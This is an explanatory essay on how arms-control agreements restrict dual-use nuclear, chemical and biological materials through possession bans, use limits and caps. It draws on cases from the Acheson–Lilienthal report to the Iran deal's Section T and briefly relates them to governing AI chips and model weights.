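# Controlling dual-use materials by restricting their use: arms-control practice and its lessons for AI

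## What dual-use materials are and how agreements limit them

A dual-use material has both civilian and weapons uses. Uranium is the best-known example. A power reactor runs on uranium that contains a few percent of the isotope uranium-235. If an enrichment plant raises that share to about 90 percent, the uranium can form the core of a bomb. Many toxic chemicals and disease-causing microbes are also dual-use. Power stations, factories and laboratories depend on such materials, so governments have seldom agreed to give them up altogether. Most arms-control agreements let states hold the materials but forbid certain uses, and set up some way to check compliance. Policy researchers now propose similar limits for the chips and models behind artificial intelligence (AI).

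Weapons uranium can also be turned into reactor fuel. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 metric tons of weapons uranium from Soviet warheads into more than 14,000 tons of reactor fuel, which it sold to the United States. In *Nuclear Swords into Electric Power Plowshares* (2014), the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that the program had eliminated about 20,000 warheads and had recently fueled about 10 percent of U.S. electricity.

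### Uranium and plutonium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are versions of one element that differ in mass. Nearly all of it is uranium-238. Only about 0.72 percent is uranium-235, which most reactors need in a higher concentration, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *What is Uranium?* (2023). Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. Plants usually enrich uranium by turning it into a gas and spinning it in fast cylinders called centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238 moves toward the wall, while the lighter uranium-235 stays nearer the center. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links many together and feeds the richer gas from each into the next.

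Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 is low-enriched (LEU), and uranium at 20 percent or above is highly enriched (HEU). Most commercial reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5 percent. HEU is used in nuclear weapons, but also in submarine reactors and some research reactors.

A state with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to about 5 percent, has already done most of the separating that a bomb requires. In natural uranium, each atom of uranium-235 comes with about 138 atoms of uranium-238. To reach 5 percent, a plant must remove about 119 of them. Going from 5 to 20 percent removes another 15, and going from 20 to 90 percent only about 4 more. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 along the way, which this arithmetic ignores. In WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026), Sébastien Philippe, a nuclear security specialist, says the early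 stages are the most laborious because there is so much more uranium-238 to remove.

The 20 percent line for uranium is also best read as a convention, set well below the grades that weapon designers prefer. The amount of uranium a weapon needs falls as enrichment rises, with no abrupt change at 20 percent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit group, estimates that a simple bomb would take more than 200 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent but only about 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, usually defined as above 90 percent. Experts disagree about the minimum enrichment that is practical for a bomb. Philippe thinks 60 percent would do for a crude weapon. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, puts the practical minimum for a warhead at 80 percent in his chapter of Elisa Harris's *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (2016).

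Plutonium offers a different route to a bomb. It hardly exists in nature, but every reactor that burns uranium fuel makes some, because uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and then decays into plutonium-239. A chemical plant can separate the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. A few countries do this to reuse the plutonium as reactor fuel. Specialists have long argued over whether plutonium from ordinary power reactors is suitable for weapons, since its mix of isotopes differs from that of plutonium made for weapons. The IAEA nonetheless treats almost all plutonium as usable in a bomb.

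The IAEA also needs a figure for how much material matters in its inspections. Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium (HEU) containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Acton reports that some experts consider these figures too high because even a beginner might be able to make an explosive with less.

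Few states can make the sensitive nuclear materials, which gives nuclear rules a major practical advantage. In 2013, Acton counted 71 states and Taiwan with nuclear activities of some significance, but only 15 states running enrichment or reprocessing plants.

### Chemicals, pathogens and the meaning of "dual-use"

Chemistry and biology have no such bottleneck. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and is used to make bleach and plastics. It was also the first toxic chemical that armies used on a large scale, in the First World War. Laboratories grow the anthrax bacterium to develop vaccines and test treatments, but the same culture could be used to produce a weapon. Doctors inject minute doses of botulinum toxin to relax muscles, yet it is one of the most poisonous substances known. Tracking quantities helps less here than with uranium, because industry handles enormous amounts of chlorine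 and a few bacteria can multiply into a great many.

Lawyers and officials do not agree on a single definition of "dual-use". Some definitions depend only on the item. Harris quotes a 2009 European Union regulation that covers items, including software, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", and U.S. export rules are similar. Under this approach, a pump or a chemical is dual-use whoever owns it. Other definitions also consider the user and the purpose. A 2004 U.S. National Academy of Sciences report described the dual-use problem in biology as the use of the same technologies for human betterment by legitimate users and for bioterrorism by others. Researchers at the University of Maryland broadened the definition to include well-meant research that might cause harm by accident.

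Export officials often use "dual-use" to mean equipment with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses, which is different from having both civilian and military uses. Acton's example is a type of pressure gauge that can monitor a centrifuge plant but is also used in other industries.

How "dual-use" is defined affects how a control works. If the term describes the item itself, officials can draw up a list and a customs officer can check a shipment against it. If the definition depends on the item's purpose, somebody has to find out who the buyer is and what the buyer intends to do with it. Governments use both approaches. American and European export laws contain lists and "catch-all" clauses, which can require a license for an unlisted item when the buyer or the expected use raises concern.

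### Three kinds of rule

A **possession rule** forbids holding a thing for any purpose. For example, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, forbids its parties from possessing nuclear weapons under any circumstances. It has 75 parties, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). The treaty bans finished weapons but not civilian holdings of uranium and plutonium.

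A **use rule** allows possessing a material but forbids using it for certain purposes. For example, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main nuclear treaty, a state without nuclear weapons may own uranium and even enrich it, but may not turn it into a bomb.

A **cap** limits the grade, amount or production capacity that a party may hold. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much it could keep. Negotiators usually add a cap to support a use rule because inspectors can measure a stock of uranium but can only infer what a government means to do with it. A low cap also leaves a government further from a weapon if it later decides to build one.

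Most agreements combine these three kinds of rule. The NPT has a possession rule for bombs, which binds the states that did not already have them, and a use rule for the materials, but no cap. Under the standard inspection agreement, as Acton points out, a state may carry on any nuclear activity so long as it declares all its nuclear material and lets inspectors check. The Iran deal added caps. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons outright, lets industry use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, and sets a low cap on the amount of the deadliest agents that a state may keep for purposes such as research.

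The mixture of caps and use rules is older than any of these treaties. The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made it unlawful for anyone in the United States to possess plutonium or enriched uranium without permission from a new Atomic Energy Commission. The act let the commission distribute material for research and medicine, but capped the amount so that no applicant could receive enough to build a bomb. It also restricted use by requiring the commission to take material back from anyone who used it "in a manner other than as disclosed in the application".

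### From secrecy to Atoms for Peace

The 1946 Act was far less flexible toward other countries. It barred the commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government, and it prohibited sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Act was the first U.S. statute to set up a program to restrict the spread of information, and it carried over the tight controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb. Nuclear technology began as a military enterprise and was put to peaceful uses later, whereas chlorine had peaceful uses before it became a weapon.

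In the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, US government advisers concluded that an agreement to outlaw atomic weapons would give no security if it relied only on inspection and policing. They proposed putting the dangerous stages of nuclear production under international control instead. The United States based a plan on their report, but it was never adopted, and the policy of denial continued.

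It did not keep the bomb an American monopoly. By 1953 the Soviet Union had tested several atomic devices. That December, in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that the knowledge would eventually spread to other countries, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers hand over part of their uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency, which would store it and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. He said one attraction of the plan was that it could start without a full system of worldwide inspection and the suspicions such a system would stir up.

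Congress rewrote the law in 1954. The U.S. Congress opened the new Act with a declaration that atomic energy is "capable of application for peaceful as well as military purposes". Acton describes the change as a move from "develop and deny" to "develop and disseminate": the United States would now sell reactors and fuel abroad, on conditions meant to keep them out of weapons programs. (He also names a third strategy, "desist and discourage", in which a state gives up a technology and urges others to do the same. The United States has followed it with reprocessing for most of the time since 1976.)

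The new agency became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under a statute that governments concluded in 1956. Its lasting job was inspection, which Eisenhower's plan had tried to postpone, and it never became the bank of nuclear material he had proposed. The IAEA's system of declarations, measurement and inspection is called safeguards.

Acton doubts that anyone had found an answer to the objection of 1946, and thinks the reversal owed more to Cold War strategy than to any new confidence in inspectors. But he also finds a gap in the original argument. The advisers asked whether inspection could prevent a state from building a bomb, but not whether the risk of exposure might deter it from trying. Safeguards depend on deterrence because inspectors cannot physically stop a government from using its uranium for weapons and can only give early warning. Whether that warning deters a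 government depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught and how it expects other states to respond.

### The main agreements

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It has been joined by 191 states, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In return, they get a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to work toward disarmament.

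The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), is in The Hague. The CWC had 193 parties in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans weapons made from germs or toxins but has no inspectorate.

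The Iran deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was a much narrower bargain. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and closer inspection, and in return China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018.

### The vocabulary of AI

For AI, the closest equivalent to a dual-use material is the AI chip, a processor built to do vast numbers of simple calculations at once. The same chips can serve a hospital or an army. Data centers run thousands of them. The calculation they do is called compute, and engineers measure it in operations. Training uses compute to create or change an AI model, while inference uses it to run a finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy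 can run the model on suitable chips.

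## Choosing between a ban on possession and a limit on use

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war, but not their production or storage. A use rule this narrow needs no inspectors, because an army knows when it is being attacked with gas. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe describe the Protocol in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) as a limit on only the most observable use of these weapons.

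Because the Geneva Protocol left stocks legal, a government could comply for years and still be able to use gas at short notice. Many governments joined on the condition that they could retaliate with gas, which reduced the ban to a promise not to use it first. Italy, a party to the Protocol, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China, and Iraq, also a party, used it against Iran in the 1980s. Ethiopia, China and Iran had little or no gas with which to retaliate. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all held large stocks during the Second World War but did not use them against each other on any scale. Fear of retaliation therefore probably explains much of the restraint that people credit to the Protocol. Governments later outlawed the stocks in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

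The world could tolerate a rule on gas that took effect only when a country first broke it. But a single atomic bomb can destroy a city, so in 1946 the US government's advisers looked for a way to stop a country long before it used one.

### The argument of 1946

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, began with the obvious proposal. Every country would promise not to build atomic bombs, keep its own uranium mines and nuclear plants, and let international inspectors in. They rejected it unanimously, for these reasons:

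1. The route to a power plant and the route to a bomb are the same for most of their length. A country that runs its own plants can switch from one to the other, and only its word stands in the way.
2. The bomb is a surprise weapon, so rival countries will fear a secret switch. That fear gives each of them a reason to start a secret program of its own.
3. Inspectors would therefore have to supply the confidence that promises cannot. They would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, and know as much as the people running the plants, since nobody can search for a factory whose working principle they have never heard of.
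4. An agency that did nothing but inspect could not manage this. One enrichment plant of the type then in use would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to check on people as well as meters, probably including students. Able scientists would not want such a job, and foreign officials questioning citizens would cause constant friction.

This argument depends mostly on rivalry between nations. The advisers stressed that their reasons were not merely technical, and that no amount of ingenuity would make inspection work while competing nations each ran dangerous plants. The case is therefore strongest for two hostile powers racing toward the same weapon, and weaker for a small country with one research reactor and no rival.

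The advisers proposed taking all the dangerous work away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every enrichment plant and every reactor that made plutonium in quantity. Countries and companies would keep the safer activities under license, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine and running small research reactors. They could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would adulterate to make it hard to use in an explosive. The advisers estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a small number of bombs.

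International ownership would change what an inspector has to prove. Under a use rule, a national uranium mine is legal, and the inspector must work out where the ore is going. Under the advisers' plan, any mine that the Authority did not run would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Barnard and colleagues thought that no country could conceal the whole effort, because the full chain from mine to bomb involved so many large and unusual projects, but they did not claim that inspectors would find every hidden mine.

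The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs. It did not rely on the Authority to defend the plants by force, since any guard could be little more than a token.

The scheme's line between safe and dangerous work depended on denaturing uranium and plutonium. Low-enriched uranium behaves roughly as the advisers hoped, but by the IAEA's standard almost no plutonium does. The advisers had warned that new discoveries might move the line.

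Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He opened his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), by telling delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". He also wanted punishments for violators that no great power could veto. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that many delegates privately thought the veto clause unrealistic.

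The Soviet Union would not give up its veto and abstained in the vote on December 31. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, gives its stated objection as the proposal's failure to prohibit the bomb. The objection had some basis, because the advisers had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. A better plan might also have failed, since Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the introduction to a collection of Soviet documents, the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

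Nobody tested international ownership, but the proposal's failure illustrates a general drawback of possession rules. Every country has to give something up, and the country in the lead has to give up the most.

### Inspection as deterrence

Acton replies, in his chapter of Harris's volume, that inspection can still deter. Specialists often compare safeguards to a burglar alarm rather than a door lock. Acton finds it odd that the advisers overlooked this deterrent effect, since they relied on deterrence to protect their own scheme.

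The record since then supports him in part. The IAEA missed Iraq's secret weapons program before 1991, although it had never claimed that its powers at the time would uncover one. North Korea, Iran and Syria obstructed its inspectors, who still gathered enough evidence for a formal finding that each country had broken its agreement. Other governments had more than a decade between the first finding against North Korea and its first nuclear test in 2006, but they failed to use that time to act. The IAEA made no formal finding against South Korea in 2004 or Egypt in 2005, despite significant violations. Acton writes that the United States worked hard to shield South Korea, its ally.

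International ownership would have given a clearer warning, but it would not have fixed this weakness, because somebody would still have had to act on the warning. The dispute over Baruch's veto clause was about this problem.

### What suppliers can impose without a treaty

Countries that hold a technology can impose either kind of rule on others by deciding what to sell. The first of Acton's three strategies is "develop and deny", which the United States followed until 1954. It imposes something close to a ban on possession, to which would-be buyers never agreed. "Develop and disseminate", the American policy on reactors since then, amounts to a limit on use, set by contract. Under "desist and discourage", a country first restrains itself, as the United States did when President Gerald Ford paused American reprocessing in 1976 and President Jimmy Carter extended the pause indefinitely a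 year later.

In practice, governments do not keep these approaches separate. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, whose joint company Urenco makes enrichment centrifuges, generally refuse to sell the technology. They made exceptions for France and the United States, but supplied the centrifuges as a "black box" that keeps the design secret from the operator. Denial can also fail, as it did when Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all built centrifuges from technology they had illicitly acquired from Urenco. Acton estimates that, even with stolen designs, enriching uranium on a meaningful scale is likely to cost at least a few hundred million dollars. Denial can therefore still delay states, especially poorer ones.

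Restraint has a different weakness. It requires somebody to weigh the risks of a technology before it exists. In 2009 the company GE Hitachi applied to build a plant that would enrich uranium with lasers. Such plants might be cheaper than centrifuges and also easier to hide. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the plant in 2012, having decided that its own role in preventing the spread of weapons was limited to checking how the company handled secrets. The company wrote its own assessment of the danger, which was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

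### Enough information, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) describes a problem for any rule that relies on inspection. Vaynman and Volpe summarize it as a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement has to reveal enough for each side to catch the other cheating, but what inspectors learn can also help an enemy plan an attack. Sometimes the inspection needed to catch cheating would reveal more than a government can safely allow, so there is no deal, even if both sides would gain from restraint.

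Vaynman and Volpe use two properties to identify which technologies create this problem. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to see more.

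Even inspectors with sweeping powers can fail to tell military production from civilian production. After the First World War, the Allies set up an intrusive inspection system to stop German factories from making arms. Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix describes how inspectors had to separate general machinery from machinery meant for war, and often could not because many machines did both jobs. One firm, Rhein-Metall, disguised its artillery production as railway work.

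The second property, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. It determines how much an inspection gives away. An inspector at a drone factory may learn about other drones built with the same parts, the country's capacity to make more in wartime, and trade secrets. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns little about tanks or aircraft. High integration therefore makes governments less willing to let inspectors in.

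Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea by scoring 24 weapon technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Five changed character over time, which gave 29 episodes in total. The last column in the table shows how many episodes they list with some agreement.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Prospects they expected | Episodes | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Best | 2 | 2 |
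| Easy to tell apart | High | Modest, because inspection reveals too much | 16 | 16 |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Modest, because cheating is hard to detect | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to tell apart | High | Worst (the "dead zone") | 5 | 1 |

They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one supported it moderately and five neither supported nor contradicted it. On a simple count, though, distinguishability matters far more than integration. Governments reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where the uses were easy to tell apart, but in only 4 of the 11 where they were hard to tell apart. In three of the 18, victors imposed the agreement on defeated countries.

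Integration has more effect on how governments check an agreement. Warships have heavy guns and armor that freighters lack, so the powers could rely on their own intelligence instead of inspections under the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed intrusive inspections, but only for a set period.

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that changed over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the late 1960s the Soviets were putting missiles in underground silos, while their space rockets grew larger and still stood on open pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and agreements to limit missiles followed in the 1970s. Other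 scholars credit better spy satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971 US intelligence estimate that stressed the growing differences between the missiles and the space rockets.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, and US officials were confident that they could spot an orbiting bomb. During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union built spacecraft that could maneuver and dock, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans insisted it was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In June 1979, while the first round was making little progress, the two governments signed a treaty limiting missiles, so bad relations alone cannot easily explain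 the lack of progress on anti-satellite weapons.

Nuclear technology is the main arms-control success among technologies whose uses are hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so the NPT needed intrusive inspections. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's military and industry, which limited what else inspectors could learn. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors to steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but they raised no concern about military secrets outside it. Chemical weapons are a mixed case. Few military units handled them, but civilian chemistry is widespread, and companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect trade secrets.

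The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. The only agreement in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. For such technologies, they suggest that governments limit behavior instead of capabilities and watch for the effects. They acknowledge that others can then respond only after the damage is done, which is also a drawback of the Geneva Protocol.

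These numbers support only tentative conclusions. Vaynman and Volpe did the scoring themselves, and where the signs conflicted, they decided which mattered most. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone. Their summary lists no talks about limiting motor vehicles, yet they score the lack of a treaty as strong support for the theory. They score the lack of treaties on early firearms and hypersonic vehicles as neutral because, they say, governments had other reasons not to want one. They also deliberately set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology.

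The study leaves out components and production tools such as semiconductors, on the grounds that governments had little to gain from limiting them. This choice works against the study's own theory, because most of the omitted cases would have supported it as dead-zone cases without agreements. For a negotiator, the larger gap is that the study does not compare possession rules with use rules, or measure how well governments kept their agreements.

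### Which facts favor which rule

The first consideration is civilian need. A ban on possession burdens civilians little when they need little of the material or can replace it. Many research reactors used to run on highly enriched uranium, and since 1978 the United States has worked on low-enriched fuels for them and helped foreign operators convert. Each conversion removes a reason to hold bomb material. Civilians could not replace chlorine in the same way, so a general ban on holding it is not feasible, and the rule has to limit its use instead.

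The choice also depends on what a violation would look like. A possession ban suits things that are hard to make and hard to hide, because an inspector only has to find them. A limit on use can work on its own if the forbidden use is obvious and the victims can survive the first violation, as was roughly true of gas on a battlefield. Nuclear weapons do not meet both conditions, so a limit on nuclear use has to forbid a much earlier step, the diversion of material, and enforcing that requires inspectors.

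Whether governments will admit those inspectors depends largely on what else the inspectors would see. A use rule that relies on close inspection is realistic for a technology that is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, but if the technology is used throughout both, governments will probably accept only limits that others can check from a distance.

A cap requires something measurable and a wide gap between the level civilians need and the level a weapon needs. Uranium meets both conditions because inspectors can measure its enrichment, and reactor fuel is enriched far less than weapon-grade material. A cap on the quantity of bacteria would achieve little because a small permitted sample can be grown into a large one. Even a measurable cap is useful only if going from the permitted level to a weapon takes long enough for other governments to react.

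For separated plutonium, unlike uranium, the facts favor a ban on possession, or at least on new reprocessing plants. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but almost any grade might serve in a bomb, so a cap on grade would achieve little and a cap on quantity would have to be very low. Most countries with nuclear power never separate plutonium, though American restraint on reprocessing has not persuaded France, Japan or Russia to do the same.

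## Writing down the forbidden purpose

Negotiators who agree to restrict how a material is used still have to define the forbidden use, and many later disputes are about that wording. UNODA, NTI and the OPCW publish the texts of the three main treaties, which set different boundaries between permitted and forbidden uses.

| Treaty | Forbidden | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, Articles II to IV | To "manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" | Nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with safeguards on the material |
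| BWC, Article I | To develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes | Germs and toxins for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" |
| CWC, Article II, which defines the weapons that Article I bans | Toxic chemicals, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention" | Toxic chemicals for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit it |

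Article II of the NPT bans making a finished object, the bomb. It does not mention uranium or plutonium, which Article III places under safeguards. A government that keeps material from the inspectors breaks Article III. The Article II ban does not cover military uses that involve no explosion, such as fueling a submarine reactor.

### The general purpose criterion

Under the other two treaties, whether the material itself counts as a weapon depends on what its holder intends to use it for. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, though the phrase appears in neither treaty.

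The CWC begins with a very wide definition. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Chlorine qualifies, and so do many medicines and pesticides. Every toxic chemical then counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose:

- peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
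- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not rely on poisoning anyone, such as burning a toxic rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control.

The types and quantities of chemicals a government holds must also be consistent with the permitted purpose it claims for them. Suppose a government keeps 50 metric tons of chlorine in an artillery depot and says it is for drinking water. An inspector can test that claim by finding out how much chlorine the country's waterworks use, what containers it normally comes in, and why it is stored at the depot.

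Munitions designed to release toxic chemicals are chemical weapons too, as is equipment designed for using those munitions. The definition covers them "together or separately", so a government can't avoid it by keeping the empty shells in one town and the chemical in another.

Because the criterion does not depend on a list, it covers agents that nobody has invented yet. The CWC's lists, called schedules, only determine which chemicals companies must declare and inspectors must check. Soviet chemists secretly developed the Novichok nerve agents late in the Cold War, and the schedules did not include them until 2020, two years after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. But a Novichok made for use as a poison was a chemical weapon from the day the treaty took effect. Diplomats finished the BWC in 1972, just as genetic engineering was beginning, but it covers engineered microbes without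 amendment because it applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production".

The drawback is that examining a substance cannot establish whether holding it is legal. The same anthrax bacteria may be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, and a legal stock can become illegal if the government changes its plans for it. The BWC eases the problem a little, since a holder who cannot justify a stock is in breach whatever it intended. But "protective" can be interpreted broadly. In the late 1990s the CIA built copies of a Soviet bomblet for scattering germs and tested them with harmless material to learn how well the design worked. Some American officials regarded this as defensive research. Others thought it might breach the BWC, because the clause on delivery devices contains no exception for protective purposes.

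In places, the CWC uses a numerical threshold instead of motive, so an inspector can apply the rule without knowing what anyone intended. It counts a plant as a chemical weapons production facility if the plant makes one of the deadliest listed agents, or any other weapons-usable chemical for which the country has no permitted use above one metric ton a year. Plants with a capacity below one ton are exempt.

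### India's "peaceful" explosion

In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and free trapped natural gas. The Soviet Union eventually set off more than 100 explosions for such purposes. A rule that banned only military explosions would have let any country build a bomb and call it an excavation charge.

The NPT closes this gap with the words "or other nuclear explosive devices", which bar non-nuclear states from having such devices for any purpose. In return, Article V promised those states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The nuclear powers would keep the devices and provide the explosions as a service, at a low price that excluded research and development costs.

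India, which had refused to join the treaty, exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on May 18, 1974, and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, which used American heavy water. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes, but neither promise mentioned explosions. The United States had told India in 1970 that it considered any nuclear explosive incompatible with their agreements, and Canada had given a similar warning in 1971, but India did not accept their reading.

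India therefore broke no NPT obligation, and it could at least argue that it had kept its contracts. The argument was weak, since both suppliers had objected in advance and a device that can move earth can also destroy a city. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the work, said publicly that the device had been a bomb. But Canada and the United States had supplied the reactor and heavy water years before the test, and proving that India had breached the contracts would not have recovered the plutonium.

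Governments responded by tightening the wording of their restrictions. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their conditions of sale. In 1978 Congress rewrote Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs American nuclear cooperation with other countries. A partner must now promise not to use American supplies for any nuclear explosive, for research on one, or for any other military purpose. This is stricter than the NPT because it also rules out military reactors.

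### Tear gas

The CWC treats tear gas as a riot control agent, which it defines as a chemical that is not listed in its schedules, quickly irritates or disables people, and stops affecting them soon after exposure ends. Police may use it, but Article I forbids soldiers to use the same canister "as a method of warfare".

A government may use tear gas on its own citizens but not in war, where soldiers under attack cannot easily tell one gas from another and may reply with something deadlier. Armies have also used tear gas to make other weapons more lethal. In Vietnam, American troops used it to drive fighters out of tunnels and bunkers.

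The treaty defines neither "law enforcement" nor "method of warfare", so cases between a street protest and a battle are difficult to classify. A 1975 American executive order allows troops to use tear gas in war for certain defensive purposes, such as controlling rioting prisoners or rescuing downed aircrew, with the president's approval. Some allies read the treaty more strictly. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theater by pumping in an anesthetic related to fentanyl, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement, and the treaty's members did not decide until 2021, by a vote, that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement.

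Some cases are much easier to judge. In November 2024 the treaty's inspectorate confirmed that a grenade and soil from a front-line trench in Ukraine contained tear gas. Riot control does not take place in a trench, so the location alone was strong evidence of a forbidden purpose, although the inspectors did not determine who had used the gas. A rule about purpose works best when the setting reveals the purpose, which it seldom does in a research laboratory.

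### Research for a reactor or a bomb

The NPT forbids manufacturing a bomb but does not define where manufacture begins. A technician who learns to cast uranium metal might be preparing fuel for a research reactor or the core of a weapon. In 1968 William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, told the Senate that the purpose of an activity would matter. Building a component that had no use outside a bomb would point to a breach, while safeguarded enrichment for a peaceful program would not. Much research falls between these examples.

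The Iran deal of 2015 tried to narrow this gray area. USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015) reproduces the text, in which Iran promised to avoid activities, "including at the R&D level", that could contribute to developing a nuclear explosive. The promise explicitly covered work on uranium and plutonium metal. Section T of the first annex then listed specific activities that Iran would give up:

1. Computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices.
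2. Systems that detonate explosives at many points at once, which can squeeze a bomb's core evenly from all sides.
3. Very fast cameras and flash X-ray machines suitable for studying the explosions used in developing a bomb.
4. Neutron sources driven by explosives, which can start the chain reaction.

Multi-point detonation and high-speed cameras also have uses in industry and conventional weapons. Iran could work with them for non-nuclear purposes if the Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's parties, approved the work and it was open to monitoring. The other two items had no such exception.

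This approach shifts the burden of proof, because an inspector who found an unapproved flash X-ray machine of the restricted kind would not have to prove why Iran had bought it. The parties could still argue about whether a particular camera was "suitable" for bomb work, and only the general promise would cover techniques missing from the list.

Section T did not set out how the IAEA would check for any of this, and in 2017 that omission led to a public dispute. Yukiya Amano, then head of the agency, asked the deal's parties to clarify the section. "Our tools are limited", he said in remarks carried by the Iranian broadcaster Press TV (2017). He contrasted Section T with other parts of the deal in which Iran had made specific commitments to the agency.

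Russia held that the IAEA had no authority over Section T. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told TASS that anyone with questions could take them to the Joint Commission. Western governments disagreed. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the United Nations, argued in Iran Watch's *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections* (2017) that the deal would mean little unless the parties shared "a common understanding of its terms". She also pointed out that Iranian officials had already refused inspections at military sites.

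Outside experts were divided too. In *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2017), David Albright, a former weapons inspector, and Olli Heinonen, who once ran the IAEA's safeguards department, argued that inspectors could not verify the section without visiting military sites. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a think tank, replied that the IAEA was already verifying it, citing the agency's August 2017 report, which named Section T among the commitments it was monitoring. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* (2017) said the criticisms had some merit but were exaggerated.

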